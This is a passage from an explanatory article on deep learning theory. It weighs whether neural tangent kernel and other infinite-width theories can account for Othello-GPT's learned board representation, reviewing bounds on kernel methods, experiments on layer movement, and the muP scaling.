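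In August 2023, participants in an online discussion of deep learning theory applied the argument to Othello-GPT. One of them first attributed the difficulty to the theory's treatment of neurons as independent draws from a single distribution. Another replied that a probe can read specific information from randomly drawn neurons. If an input has five pixels and each neuron responds to one pixel chosen at random, a wide layer contains many neurons for every pixel, and a linear probe can recover any pixel's value. On this view, Othello-GPT is surprising because neurons that detect the state of the board would be vanishingly rare at initialization, and training in the kernel regime can't make them more common.

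Li and colleagues' random-network baseline is consistent with this, since their probes recovered little about the discs' colours from an untrained network. But a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of all its features, which can compute something that no single feature computes. The scarcity of individual detectors therefore does not show that a kernel machine cannot compute the board state.

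### Transfer to a new task

Developers often train a network on one task and then continue training it on another for which they have less data. The usual explanation for why this works is that the first task produces features that are useful for the second. In the kernel regime, the kernel is the same after the first task as before it, so only the starting function carries over. If the network has learned f₁ on the first task, and the second has inputs X₂ and targets y₂, training to convergence with squared error gives

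f(x) = f₁(x) + K(x,X₂) K(X₂,X₂)⁻¹ (y₂ − f₁(X₂))

With a fixed kernel, starting from the function learned on an old task can increase the error on a new one. In the first example in the background section, the kernel 2^(−|x − x′|) fitted an old task with targets 6 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 2, giving the function f₁. Suppose the new task reverses the signs, so the targets are −6 and −9, and the learner sees only the target at x = 0. If it starts from f₁, it must correct its prediction there by −12. A quarter of this correction carries over to x = 2, where the prediction becomes 9 − 3 = 6, an error of 15. A learner that starts from zero predicts −1.5 at x = 2, an error of 7.5. Training on the old task has therefore doubled the error, although a network with features suited to the old task could solve the new one by reversing its output weights.

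The 2021 post originally claimed that NTK models can't do transfer learning at all. After johnswentworth pointed out that the starting function influences which solution training reaches, the author revised the claim to say that they do the minimal amount of transfer possible. For example, learning one image task that depends on eyes would help with another only if the eyes were related to the output in the same way in both.

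johnswentworth also found a study by Maddox and co-authors that appeared to show transfer with an NTK. The post's author read it and found that the researchers had first trained the network by ordinary gradient descent and then computed the trained network's kernel, so the result doesn't show that a kernel fixed at random initialization can support transfer. johnswentworth moved moderately towards the author's view after the author described another study, which compared trained networks with their initial kernels.

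### How much a fixed set of features can capture

Whether random features can fit a target depends on how many independent features there are compared with how many different targets they might have to fit, not on how rarely a single feature resembles the target. Suppose the target is a particular weighted sum of 60 independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one, and every random feature is another such sum with weights in a random direction. The chance that a given feature has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the target, positive or negative, is below one in 10²¹. Yet combining 60 of these features is enough to reproduce the target exactly, because 60 random directions almost surely span the whole space of weighted sums.

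This can be made exact. For two functions g and h of the input, let ⟨g, h⟩ be the average of g(x)h(x) over the input distribution. Let h₁, …, h_M be M possible targets that are orthonormal, which means that ⟨h, h⟩ = 1 for each of them and ⟨h, h′⟩ = 0 for every pair. For targets with mean zero, this makes them uncorrelated, with variance one. Now take all the weighted sums of the fixed features. If they form a space of dimension D, choose an orthonormal basis e₁, …, e_D for it. The best approximation to target h_j within this space captures the following share of its variance:

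c_j = Σᵢ ⟨h_j, eᵢ⟩²

Adding these shares over all the targets, and changing the order of the sums, gives

Σⱼ c_j = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨h_j, eᵢ⟩² ≤ D

The inequality holds because, for each basis function eᵢ, the inner sum over the targets is the squared length of eᵢ's projection onto the space the targets span. That projection can't be longer than eᵢ, which has length one, so each of the D basis functions contributes at most one to the total. Dividing by M shows that the features capture at most D/M of the variance on average. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, prove a more general result that allows some correlation between the targets.

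The bound still applies to an infinitely wide network, even though it has infinitely many features, because its kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_N), one for each of the N training inputs. All the functions it can learn from those inputs therefore lie in a space of dimension at most N. (If the network's output is nonzero before training, that adds one more dimension.) Kamath and colleagues use the same fact to turn their bound on the number of features into a bound on the number of examples.

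### Parities of ten bits

Let the input be 60 independent fair bits, each +1 or −1. The parity of a chosen set of bits is their product, so flipping any one of them changes its sign. Multiplying two different parities cancels the bits they share and leaves a product of the others, which averages to zero, so the parities are orthonormal. There are 75,394,027,566 ways to choose ten bits from 60, so M is about 7.5 × 10¹⁰.

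Li and colleagues' 20 million synthetic games, with about 60 moves each, contain roughly 1.2 × 10⁹ positions. A kernel machine with this many training strings captures at most

1.2 × 10⁹ / 7.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.6%

of the variance on average over the ten-bit parities. No choice of kernel can raise this average.

A kernel machine can usually fit its training data perfectly, so the difficulty is generalizing to new inputs. For example, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that the tangent kernel of a one-hidden-layer network with quadratic activations can exactly fit training data for modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock.

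*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) gives a similar result about the functions that kernel regression actually learns, rather than the best its features would allow. It assigns each target a learnability, which rises from zero to one as the training set grows. The learnabilities of a complete set of orthonormal targets sum to at most the number of training examples, and to exactly that number when the regression has no regularization. A kernel that is better for some targets must therefore be worse for others. Suppose a kernel learned the parities of 60 bits strictly in order of size. There are about 442 million parities of up to seven bits and about 2.6 billion of eight bits. With 1.2 billion examples, the kernel would stop partway through the eight-bit parities and learn nothing about those of ten bits.

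Other algorithms need far fewer examples. A parity is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the hidden set from little more than 60 random strings. However, ordinary neural network training doesn't find it easily either. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that, without intermediate reasoning steps, parity is hard for differentiable models that learn from gradients averaged over the data. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs transformers that compute the parity of a whole string, but a standard transformer with the same number of layers and heads failed to learn it from examples.

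Parities of fair bits therefore show that fixed kernels have severe limits, but they don't explain why a trained transformer would do better. To explain that, the critics need a task that gradient descent can learn but no reasonable kernel can.

### From the average to every target

The D/M bound limits only the average over targets, so a kernel could still happen to suit the one target that matters. In the extreme case, a kernel whose only feature is the parity of the first ten bits learns that parity from a single example but cannot learn any other parity.

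Symmetry can rule out such luck if rearranging the bits of both inputs in the same way never changes the kernel's score. The NTK of an infinitely wide, fully connected network has this property because it depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. Rearranging the bits can turn any ten-bit parity into any other, and it leaves the distribution of fair bits unchanged. The expected result over random training sets is therefore the same for every ten-bit parity, so the 1.6% limit applies to each of them.

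The argument requires the kernel, the input distribution and the family of targets to be symmetric. It also requires a large enough family. Rearranging the bits does not change the parity of all 60, so that function is the only member of its family and D/M gives no useful limit. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) notes that the parity of all the bits is the hardest function of binary inputs for many fully connected kernels. Yet choosing an activation function that produces a more suitable kernel dramatically improved performance on it.

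A similar argument uses rotations instead of rearrangements. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) begin with a linear target on d Gaussian inputs and features that are linear functions in random directions. With at most d/2 features, the best weighted sum of them almost always leaves at least a quarter of the target's variance unexplained. This holds whatever the target's direction, because the features are equally likely to point in any direction.

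### A single neuron as the target

Yehudai and Shamir's main theorems concern a target that is itself one neuron, max(0, w·x + b), with d independent Gaussian inputs. The features can be almost any functions, including random deep networks of any size, provided that their choice doesn't depend on the target and they are not exponentially large. If a weighted sum of r features approximates the neuron with a mean squared error of 1/50 or less, then

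r × (largest weight) ≥ exp(c·d) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

The proof adds about 6d² such neurons with different values of b to make a wave-like function. When the wave runs in a random direction, its correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small on average, so a moderate number of features with moderate weights can't approximate it. If those features could approximate every neuron in the wave closely enough, the sum of the approximations would approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they can't approximate that closely.

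One version of the theorem requires the features to begin with a random linear transformation of the input, as an ordinary untrained network does. By rotational symmetry, the result then holds for a target neuron pointing in any direction. Another version drops this requirement and covers kernel methods in general, but it shows only that the result holds for at least one target neuron.

Gradient methods can train a single neuron to match another on Gaussian inputs, so this result tests kernels on a task that is easy for gradient descent. The existing proofs usually leave out b, but Yehudai and Shamir don't expect the omission to matter. Kamath and colleagues later strengthened the theorem by showing that the number of features must grow exponentially, whatever the size of the weights.

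However, the target in these theorems has weights with a total length of d³ and a b as large as about 6d⁴, so its squared output can be of order d⁸, which makes an error of 1/50 tiny by comparison. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) survey such results in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* and list the error that Yehudai and Shamir's theorem guarantees as only of order 1/n⁸, where n is the number of inputs. The theorem rules out a near-perfect approximation, but a kernel could still capture almost all of the target's variation.

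### Variance and classification error

These bounds all use squared error, but researchers usually judge a board representation by how often a probe classifies a tile correctly. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1, and a predictor's output always has the correct sign, with magnitude 1 on 99.9% of inputs and 1,000 on the rest. The predictor classifies every input correctly, but even after the best possible rescaling, it captures only 0.4% of the variance.

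Kamath and colleagues explain why nobody has proved equally strong bounds for classification. For any explicitly described family of targets, such a bound would imply that small circuits with two layers of threshold gates cannot compute certain functions, and proving that is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory. They do prove a weaker bound for the case where the label is always a copy of one of n bits. A linear or kernel method then needs a number of examples proportional to n, while a direct search for the right bit needs only about log n.

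They also show that, for some families of targets, an exact representation requires exponentially many features, but random features can achieve a small classification error with only polynomially many. A proof that no modest set of features represents every possible Othello board exactly would therefore not settle whether a kernel machine could get most boards right.

### A problem that gradient descent solves

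Malach and colleagues constructed a problem that gradient descent solves perfectly but on which every kernel of reasonable size does little better than always answering zero. The input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the parity of a hidden subset of k bits. For each input, the bits are fair with probability 1 − α, and with probability α they are independently biased towards +1, with mean ½.

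Because the inputs are biased, the hidden bits can be distinguished from the irrelevant ones by their average product with the label. This is α/2^(k−1) for a hidden bit and α/2^(k+1), four times smaller, for an irrelevant bit. The network starts as a linear function of the bits, with all its adjustable weights at zero. One step of gradient descent moves the weights of the hidden bits to about 4/n and the others to about 1/n. A fixed component of the network computes the parity of all bits with weights of at least 3/n, so after this step the network predicts every label correctly.

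The tangent kernel at the start is only a multiple of the inner product of the two inputs, so it can learn only linear functions. More generally, let M be the number of possible hidden sets. For any kernel with p features, there is at least one hidden set on which it can't improve on the loss of the zero predictor, which is ½, by more than

α/2 + p/(2M)

The second term is the D/M bound again, halved because Malach and colleagues define the loss as half the squared error. If k is about log₂ n and α shrinks as n grows, M grows faster than any polynomial in n, and both terms become negligible for any kernel with a polynomial number of features.

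The network in this proof is artificial because its parity component was built in by hand, so Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons on the parity of seven unknown bits out of 128. It learned the parity when α was above zero. The network has about 17,000 parameters and there are about 95 billion possible sets of seven bits, so a kernel with one feature per parameter would gain almost nothing beyond the α/2 term.

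The same work contains a result in favour of kernels. If a network's initial output is zero everywhere and gradient descent reaches a low error, the tangent kernel must do better than the zero predictor, though the guaranteed advantage may be tiny. This is because gradient descent can't leave its starting point unless some small change in the parameters reduces the loss, and the linearized network can make the same change.

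Even this guarantee disappears when the initial output isn't zero. In another of their problems, the label is again the parity of a hidden set of bits, but a small fraction of the inputs have random labels and reveal the hidden set, with +1 for each bit in the set and −1 for every other bit. Gradient descent can learn the set from these inputs if the network starts by predicting −1 everywhere. The tangent kernel at that starting point has no advantage over the zero predictor, and any kernel of polynomial size chosen before seeing the inputs has at most an exponentially small advantage. Gradient descent succeeds here because it can adapt its features to the inputs, which a kernel chosen in advance can't do.

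### Is the colour of a disc a hard target?

An Othello disc changes colour every time a player captures it. If sₜ is −1 when move t flips the disc and +1 otherwise, its current colour is its original colour multiplied by s₁s₂s₃…, which is a parity. This parity is the best reason to expect a fixed kernel to have difficulty with the board. The input also doesn't include the flips, so the network has to compute them from the earlier moves.

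But the resemblance is weaker than it looks. A captured disc takes the colour of the player who captured it, so we can find its colour from the last player to place or flip it, without counting earlier flips. The difficult part is deciding which moves captured the disc, since this depends on the colours of other discs at the time.

Flips also don't behave like fair bits. Suppose a disc has ten independent chances to flip, each with a probability of 5%. A weighted sum of the ten indicators sₜ then captures about a third of the variance in the disc's colour, whereas it would capture none if the bits were fair. Real flips aren't independent either, and a kernel machine could exploit regularities of this kind, as rules such as the one about A4 in the previous section do.

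Applying the D/M bound to Othello also requires a large enough family of targets. Othello has one set of rules and 64 tiles, and a bound of D/64 is useless when D is in the millions. Renaming the tiles could give a larger family of games. If a transformer's token vectors start out as independent draws from the same distribution, its infinite-width kernel treats all the names alike, so it can't happen to suit the real board layout better, and on average it would do equally well at every renamed version. However, each version has its own set of legal transcripts, while the D/M proof assumes that all the targets share the same inputs. The transcripts also contain information about the layout, since players can place a disc only next to an occupied tile.

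Othello games and causal transformers also lack symmetry under reordering of the moves. Reordering a legal game can make it illegal, and in a causal transformer, where each position can use only itself and earlier positions, moving a token changes which other positions have access to it. The closest theoretical work appears to be *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (2024), which studies transformers in the Gaussian-process limit and argues that they favour functions that change little when the tokens are reordered. This bias could be a handicap in Othello, where the same moves in a different order can leave different colours on the board. But the paper's quantitative predictions apply to datasets that have this symmetry, which Othello games lack.

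No published theorem appears to give a lower bound for a transformer's NTK on Othello or any similar state-tracking task. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) uses a tangent kernel to prove that training converges when the kernel is well conditioned. In the 2023 discussion, one participant suggested analysing the spectrum of transformer NTKs to find which functions they can learn, and remarked that nobody had done it. Without such an analysis, the theorems make it plausible that a fixed kernel would need far more games than Othello-GPT did, but they don't prove it. The rare-feature argument is much stronger as a claim about individual neurons, because a neuron that keeps its random function can't become a detector for the colour of D5, however many games the network is trained on.

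## The case that fixed-kernel theories explain more than critics allow

A feature can be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents the board this way. A sum over hundreds of activations can change a lot even if no single activation does. A defender of the kernel account can therefore accept that no neuron becomes a detector for the colour of the disc on square D5, and still ask whether the layer as a whole comes to encode it. Other defenders attribute kernels' shortcomings to the optimizer researchers have paired with them, or value the theory as a baseline because it leaves out feature learning.

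### Movement of a whole layer

In the comments on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, johnswentworth pointed out that researchers often read features from combinations of neurons. His example was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The post's author replied that most combinations don't help. Suppose someone adds up 10,000 activations from a layer of 100 million, choosing them without regard to training. Training changes each activation by about 0.0001, so the sum changes by at most about 1. But the original activations have random signs and already add up to about 100, which is much larger than the change.

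johnswentworth answered that PCA doesn't choose its combinations at random, and he expected it to pick out the directions in which training had produced correlated changes. The author then agreed that some combinations do change by a fixed amount at any width. One example weights each neuron by the output's partial derivative with respect to it. The author suspected that combinations of this kind account for all the appreciable movement, but had no proof.

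St-Arnaud and colleagues used a ReLU network with two hidden layers to test their claim that the layer moves as a whole. They trained it on part of text8, a standard collection of English text, and compared the last hidden layer before and after training. The right-hand column below extrapolates from the narrower network, assuming both obey NTK theory. Under that theory, each neuron's change should shrink like 1/√n, and the length of the layer's change should stay the same.

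| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 | Width 30,000, as NTK theory implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 | about 4.9 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 | about 0.055 |
| Ratio of the two | 51 | 77 | about 89 |

The ratio supports their main point. It would be 1 if only one neuron had changed, so the change must be spread over a great many neurons. However, the largest change in one neuron rose by 44% when it should have fallen by about 42%, and the layer's total change more than doubled. This could happen if the wider network was trained for longer, if the learning rate rose with width, or if the optimizer rescaled its own steps. The paper doesn't report the learning rate, optimizer or number of steps, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The figures are poor evidence about the kernel regime because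 the networks don't follow its most basic prediction.

### What the movement contains

We can use the theory to work out what a layer's change during training would encode. Take a fully connected network with a linear last hidden layer of n neurons and much wider layers below it. Let h(x) be the last hidden layer's activations, and let the readout vector vₖ list the weights from that layer to output k, so that the output is fₖ(x) = vₖ·h(x)/√n. In the kernel regime, the readout vectors stay close to their initial values, and the kernel K′ of the layers below stays at its infinite-width limit.

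St-Arnaud and colleagues quote an equation from Jacot and colleagues for the rate at which the last hidden layer changes. They don't take the following step, but under these assumptions one can integrate the equation over training to get

h(x) − h₀(x) ≈ (1/√n) Σₖ cₖ(x) vₖ

cₖ(x) = Σⱼ K′(x, xⱼ) Rₖ(xⱼ)

Here Rₖ(xⱼ) is the network's error on output k for training example xⱼ, summed over all training steps. The coefficient cₖ(x) adds up those errors for a new input x, weighting each by how similar x is to that training example. The layer therefore moves along one fixed direction per output, drawn at random before training.

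For example, suppose a network has one output, 10,000 neurons and readout weights of +1 or −1, and that cₖ(x) = 3. Each neuron moves by 0.03, the layer moves by a length of 3, and the output changes by 10,000 × 0.03/100 = 3. The output is by definition the layer's component along the readout vector, so when the layer moves in that direction, the output changes by the same amount.

Othello-GPT has one output for each of its 60 possible moves, and the errors come from predicting the next move, so the 60 coefficients carry information about legal moves but do not separately encode the board. When one empty tile remains, for example, the player either can or cannot move there, while the 63 discs on the board can have a huge number of colour arrangements. Because the coefficients are real numbers, small variations in them could reveal a little more about the board. But a simple function of the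 output could recover the same information, so it would not be emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

Othello-GPT also learned only from errors in its predicted moves, and training produced intermediate functions that later layers use to compute legal moves. In the kernel regime, by contrast, training on the same errors adds a small copy of the output to otherwise random activations.

The number of directions depends on the assumptions. With a ReLU on the last hidden layer, a neuron moves only for inputs that activate it, and only in response to training examples that also do. This masks each readout vector in many ways, so the layer can move in more than 60 directions. If the lower layers are no wider than the last one, as in the text8 experiment, the movement also has components along other vectors that the initial weights determine. In both cases the coefficients are still sums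 of output errors weighted by similarity, but with several similarity scores instead of one.

A similar calculation applies to the earlier hidden layers, whose values before the nonlinearity move along the gradients of the outputs at the training inputs, as the post's author suspected. The calculation is for fully connected networks, and nobody appears to have carried it out for a transformer.

### Why the layer's similarities barely change

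In their Proposition 4, St-Arnaud and colleagues claim that the inner product of a layer's activations on two inputs keeps changing during training, even in the infinite-width limit. They take this as a sign that the layer learns statistical relations between inputs. If gₖ = f₀ₖ + cₖ is output k after adding the contribution of the lower layers' training, the derivation gives the size of the change:

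h(x)·h(x′) − h₀(x)·h₀(x′) ≈ Σₖ [gₖ(x) gₖ(x′) − f₀ₖ(x) f₀ₖ(x′)]

The right-hand side doesn't grow with width, but the inner product on the left starts at about n, so the relative change is of order 1/n. If each of 60 outputs contributed a change of 1, the similarities in a layer with a million neurons would change by about 0.006%.

Proposition 4 is right that the inner product changes, but the change becomes negligible as the layer widens. This isn't apparent from the published proof because one step replaces the n × n matrix VᵀV/n, where the rows of V are the readout vectors, with the identity matrix. The rank of VᵀV/n can't exceed the number of outputs, which stays fixed as n grows, so it can't approach the identity. St-Arnaud and colleagues also explain that they keep the last hidden layer finite while the other layers become infinitely wide, so their result is narrower than the claim that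 infinite width permits changing features.

The same calculation answers johnswentworth's point about PCA. The leading components of a wide layer have variance proportional to n across inputs, while the movement has variance of about one, so PCA would find nearly the same leading components after training as before. A probe trained to predict legal moves could still find the readout directions, because it can use a direction with little variance.

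These estimates are less useful for a network as small as Othello-GPT. It has 512 activations per layer, so the same sum over 60 outputs gives a relative change of about 12%, and its outputs may change by much more than 1. The derivation applies to the kernel regime, and a network this narrow may not be in that regime.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also object to an experiment by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, in which word embeddings from an NTK model were useless for analogies. By their account, the network had one hidden layer and each word had its own input coordinate, so different words started with independent random embeddings. They reply that a second hidden layer and ReLU activations make the embeddings correlated.

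That is true, but their own formula gives the same correlation after the first ReLU layer, 1/π or about 0.32, for every pair of different words, whether they are "cat" and "dog" or "cat" and "Tuesday". A correlation that is the same for every pair can't help with analogies. Training would have to supply the relations between particular words, but its effect on the layer's similarities vanishes as width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not claim that the kernel regime outperforms muP or the mean-field limit, and they present their result as a reason to study the kernel regime's features further.

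### Selecting features instead of learning them

A bolder defence accepts that features stay frozen and argues that this doesn't matter. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, contends that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that training could have produced, so the output weights only have to select the useful ones. To express this, let ω be the weights that determine one hidden neuron, g(x; ω) its activation, ρ(ω) the density of such neurons at initialization, and M(ω) their output weight. The network computes

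f(x) = ∫ ρ(ω) g(x; ω) M(ω) dω

Suppose feature learning would change the density from ρ to ρ′. Multiplying the output weights by ρ′/ρ while keeping the neurons fixed gives the same function. Sernau proves a version of this for small steps, provided the initial density is smooth and nonzero for every ω.

Infinite width directly answers the rare-feature argument, because a detector that is extremely rare in a finite layer does exist in an infinite one. But its output weight must be large enough to make up for its rarity. Suppose one neuron in 10¹² detects the colour of D5 at initialization, and feature learning would raise this to one in 100. To match this with frozen neurons, the detectors' output weights would have to be ten billion times larger. Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound allows this trade-off, since it applies to the number of features multiplied by the largest weight.

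Gradient descent has no obvious way to find such weights. If they start at zero, each neuron's weight is the sum over training examples of its activation times the error. The weight of a perfect detector, whose activation always has the right sign to reduce the error, would grow in proportion to the number of examples N. An irrelevant neuron's weight would grow roughly in proportion to √N, because its contributions mostly cancel. After the 1.2 billion positions in Othello-GPT's training data, the detector's weight would be about 35,000 times larger than an irrelevant neuron's, which is far below ten billion.

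Sernau argues that gradient descent will find the useful weights because the gradient is nonzero whenever a small change to the output weights would lower the loss. But this argument concerns only the training loss. The limits in the previous section concern predictions on new inputs, and they apply to the frozen model as they do to any other kernel machine.

Freezing the hidden weights also replaces the NTK with the kernel of the Gaussian-process limit, which leaves out the training of the layers below. Sernau argues that this omission loses nothing because those layers are effectively frozen already. But St-Arnaud and colleagues base their case on the layers' collective movement, which does change the output. The two defences therefore describe different models, and a result for one model need not hold for the other.

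### An infinite-width limit for an Adam-like optimizer

Kernels often do worse than trained networks, and Sernau blames the optimizer rather than missing features. The usual NTK derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam or something similar. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, called momentum, and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients have typically been small still takes steps of a useful size.

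This division stops Adam from having a simple kernel form. With plain gradient descent on one example at a time, and output weights that start at zero, the trained model is

f(x) = −α Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ

where α is the learning rate and eᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at step i. The sum over infinitely many neurons disappears into K. Adam would need a separate running average for every neuron's output weight, and an infinite layer has infinitely many of them.

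Sernau's variant averages the squared gradients over all the neurons, which leaves one number per output. The trained model then becomes

f(x) = −α Σᵢ bᵢ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ

The multiplier bᵢ has one entry per output and combines the effects of momentum and the step size. For the same gradient, an output whose recent gradients were typically about 0.01 in size takes steps a hundred times larger than one whose gradients were typically about 1. This could matter in language modelling, where many tokens are rare. But the kernel K is the same in both formulas, so the new optimizer changes the weight of each training example without changing which inputs count as similar. The average also removes Adam's adjustments for individual neurons, which would have given larger steps to neurons that are rarely active.

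Sernau tested the idea on a six-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and an embedding size of 512, which ran for 40,000 training steps on C4, a large collection of web text. The experiment changed only the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. It compared four versions at several widths:

- an ordinary MLP
- an MLP whose first weight matrix stayed frozen at its random values
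- a finite kernel model based on plain gradient descent
- a finite kernel model based on the Adam-like variant

The plain kernel did worse than the frozen MLP, even though neither could learn features inside the block. The Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen MLP. These results are reasonable evidence that the optimizer causes part of the kernel's usual disadvantage, at least in this model. The paper shows the final losses only in a chart.

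This doesn't show that feature learning is unimportant. That depends on how the frozen MLP compares with the ordinary one, and Sernau leaves the prediction that their performance converges at infinite width to future work. Nor was the whole transformer a kernel machine. Only the MLPs changed, so the attention layers and token embeddings could presumably still learn, as could each frozen MLP's output weights, which affect the input to every later layer. A world representation could therefore form through ordinary feature learning outside the frozen matrices, and Sernau did not examine any internal representations.

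### What good predictions imply about the inside

In the 2021 comments, johnswentworth also argued that the evidence strongly suggested that NTK and Gaussian-process models capture everything important about a network's performance on its original task. He reasoned that if such models also can't learn features, then features have nothing to do with good performance, and transfer to new tasks must work for a completely different reason. He found it more plausible that people had misread the theorems than that this conclusion was true. The post's author disputed the premise because the close matches came from fairly simple tasks and the agreement seemed to weaken on harder ones.

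If a kernel machine chose legal Othello moves as reliably as Othello-GPT, that would prove the task can be done without learned features, but not that the kernel machine encodes the board. Two systems can give the same answers by different means. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network, for instance, usually chose legal moves but did not appear to use the board it encoded.

Even if a fixed kernel could predict legal moves, it would not follow that Othello-GPT itself works like a kernel. The results of probing and editing its board representation would still stand. But the kernel's success would weaken one popular explanation for that representation, that the network had to encode the board to predict legal moves. The explanation would then have to be that gradient descent in a transformer favours this solution over others that work equally well.

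### The kernel as a baseline

The most modest defence is that the NTK can be useful even if it doesn't explain Othello-GPT. In the August 2023 discussion, one participant agreed that the theory could at best be provisional and proposed using it as a baseline without feature learning. Researchers could look for phenomena that it fails to reproduce and ask which theory of feature learning predicts them best. They could also examine the individual examples that a kernel gets wrong. Since the NTK treats each neuron's weights as independent of the others, those examples may be the ones that need several neurons to work together as a circuit.

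A sceptic asked whether anyone had used the NTK to explain why language models can do one real-world task and not another. Nobody offered an example. The proposer replied that most other theories of deep learning, and most interpretability research, had the same shortcoming.

The kernel is a useful baseline only if it differs from the trained network in little besides feature learning. In Sernau's experiment, however, part of the plain kernel's deficit came from the optimizer. The frozen MLP, whose hidden weights stay fixed, can separate the two effects. The gap between it and an ordinary network trained with the same optimizer measures what learned features contribute. The remaining gap between the frozen MLP and the kernel has other causes.

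Depth can also spoil the comparison. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that in very deep, fully connected ReLU networks, the NTK gives almost the same similarity to every pair of different inputs. If we scale the kernel so that each input has similarity 1 to itself, the similarity between different inputs of length one approaches ¼, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. At exactly ¼, a kernel machine that starts from zero and trains to convergence on N examples gives every new input the prediction

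f(x) = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)/(N + 3)

A very deep kernel predicts almost the average of the training targets, whatever the input. It could therefore fail on Othello simply because it can't distinguish one game from another, which would reveal little about feature learning. The problem is milder at practical depths. St-Arnaud and colleagues recommend moderate depth and early stopping, and report 87.4% accuracy on handwritten digits with a depth of 30 and a dataset of only 500 images.

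Another reason kernels have done badly on hard tasks may be the amount of computation they require. The 2021 post acknowledged that researchers had tried them less on such tasks, because exact kernel regression compares every training example with every other. For Othello-GPT's 1.2 billion positions, the matrix K(X,X) would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, or nearly six exabytes at four bytes each. Sernau's formula avoids storing this matrix, but each prediction still requires a comparison with every earlier training example.

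The proposer's other idea, analysing the spectrum of transformer NTKs, would be an easier first step. Mathematicians have made considerable progress on this for fully connected networks. In work that St-Arnaud and colleagues cite, Murray and co-authors described the whole spectrum for data on a sphere in 2023, and Bietti and Bach proved that for uniformly distributed data on a sphere, extra depth does not enlarge the class of functions that a ReLU network's NTK can represent. Nobody appears to have done the same for a transformer's NTK.

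A numerical version for Othello looks feasible. The kernel matrix for 20,000 sampled positions would have 400 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. A kernel machine needs the fewest examples to learn functions that lie along the matrix's leading eigenvectors. Researchers could measure how much of each move's legality, and of each tile's "mine" or "yours" label, lies along them. If legality lay mostly along these eigenvectors and the labels did not, a kernel machine could learn to predict legal moves before it could learn the board. If both lay mostly along much later eigenvectors, the critics would have the quantitative evidence about Othello that their theorems don't yet provide.

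## The case for infinite-width theories in which features are learned

A theorist can also keep infinite width and drop the kernel. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, attribute the frozen features to how NTK theory scales weights and learning rates with width. They propose another scaling, muP, under which every layer keeps learning at any width. According to Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, many researchers had come to believe that width itself froze the features.

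The scaling matters because random initial weights and weight updates add up differently. A hidden neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and sums the products. At initialization, the weights have mean zero and are unrelated to the activations, so most of the products cancel, and 10,000 products of size 1 add up to about 100. Gradient descent computes the updates from activations much like the ones they will later multiply. The products of updates and activations therefore tend to share a sign, and 10,000 of them can add up to nearly 10,000. As a result, a scaling that suits the initial weights may be wrong for the updates.

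### Three powers of width

Yang and Hu study a family of scalings that they call abc-parametrizations, in fully connected networks of width n. Each member of the family sets three things as powers of n:

- the weights in layer l are n^(−a_l) times the parameters that training adjusts
- those parameters start as independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance n^(−2b_l)
- the learning rate is η n^(−c), where η doesn't depend on width

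For a network with one hidden layer, the main choices are as follows.

| Scaling | First-layer multiplier | Output multiplier | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1 | 1/√n | 1 | η |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1/n | 1 | ηn |
| muP | √n | 1/√n | 1/n | η |

The mean-field and muP rows describe the same network. Doubling a multiplier and halving the parameter behind it leaves the weight's value unchanged but makes each training step change the weight four times as much. Dividing the learning rate by four cancels this difference. In deeper networks, muP gives the middle layers a multiplier of 1 and an initial variance of 1/n.

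### One gradient step under each scaling

Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so that its output is a multiplier times the sum of vᵢuᵢx over all neurons. Let the only training example be x = 1 with target 1, let the loss be half the squared error, and suppose the random draw happens to give an output of zero. Set η to ½. Under muP, in its mean-field form, one step adds vᵢ/2 to each uᵢ and uᵢ/2 to each vᵢ. Under the NTK scaling, the same step adds vᵢ/(2√n) and uᵢ/(2√n). With 10,000 neurons, the results are:

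| After one step | NTK scaling | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the training example | 1 | 1 |
| Typical change in a weight | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between a neuron's two weights | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Kernel K(1, 1), initially 2 | 2.00005 | 2.5 |

(The muP kernel includes the factor of n from the learning rate.) Both networks now fit the example. The NTK network does so with a correlation of only 0.01 because its output multiplier is a hundred times larger. As the width grows, the NTK network's kernel stays at 2, while its correlation and the changes to its weights shrink to zero. The values in the muP column stay the same.

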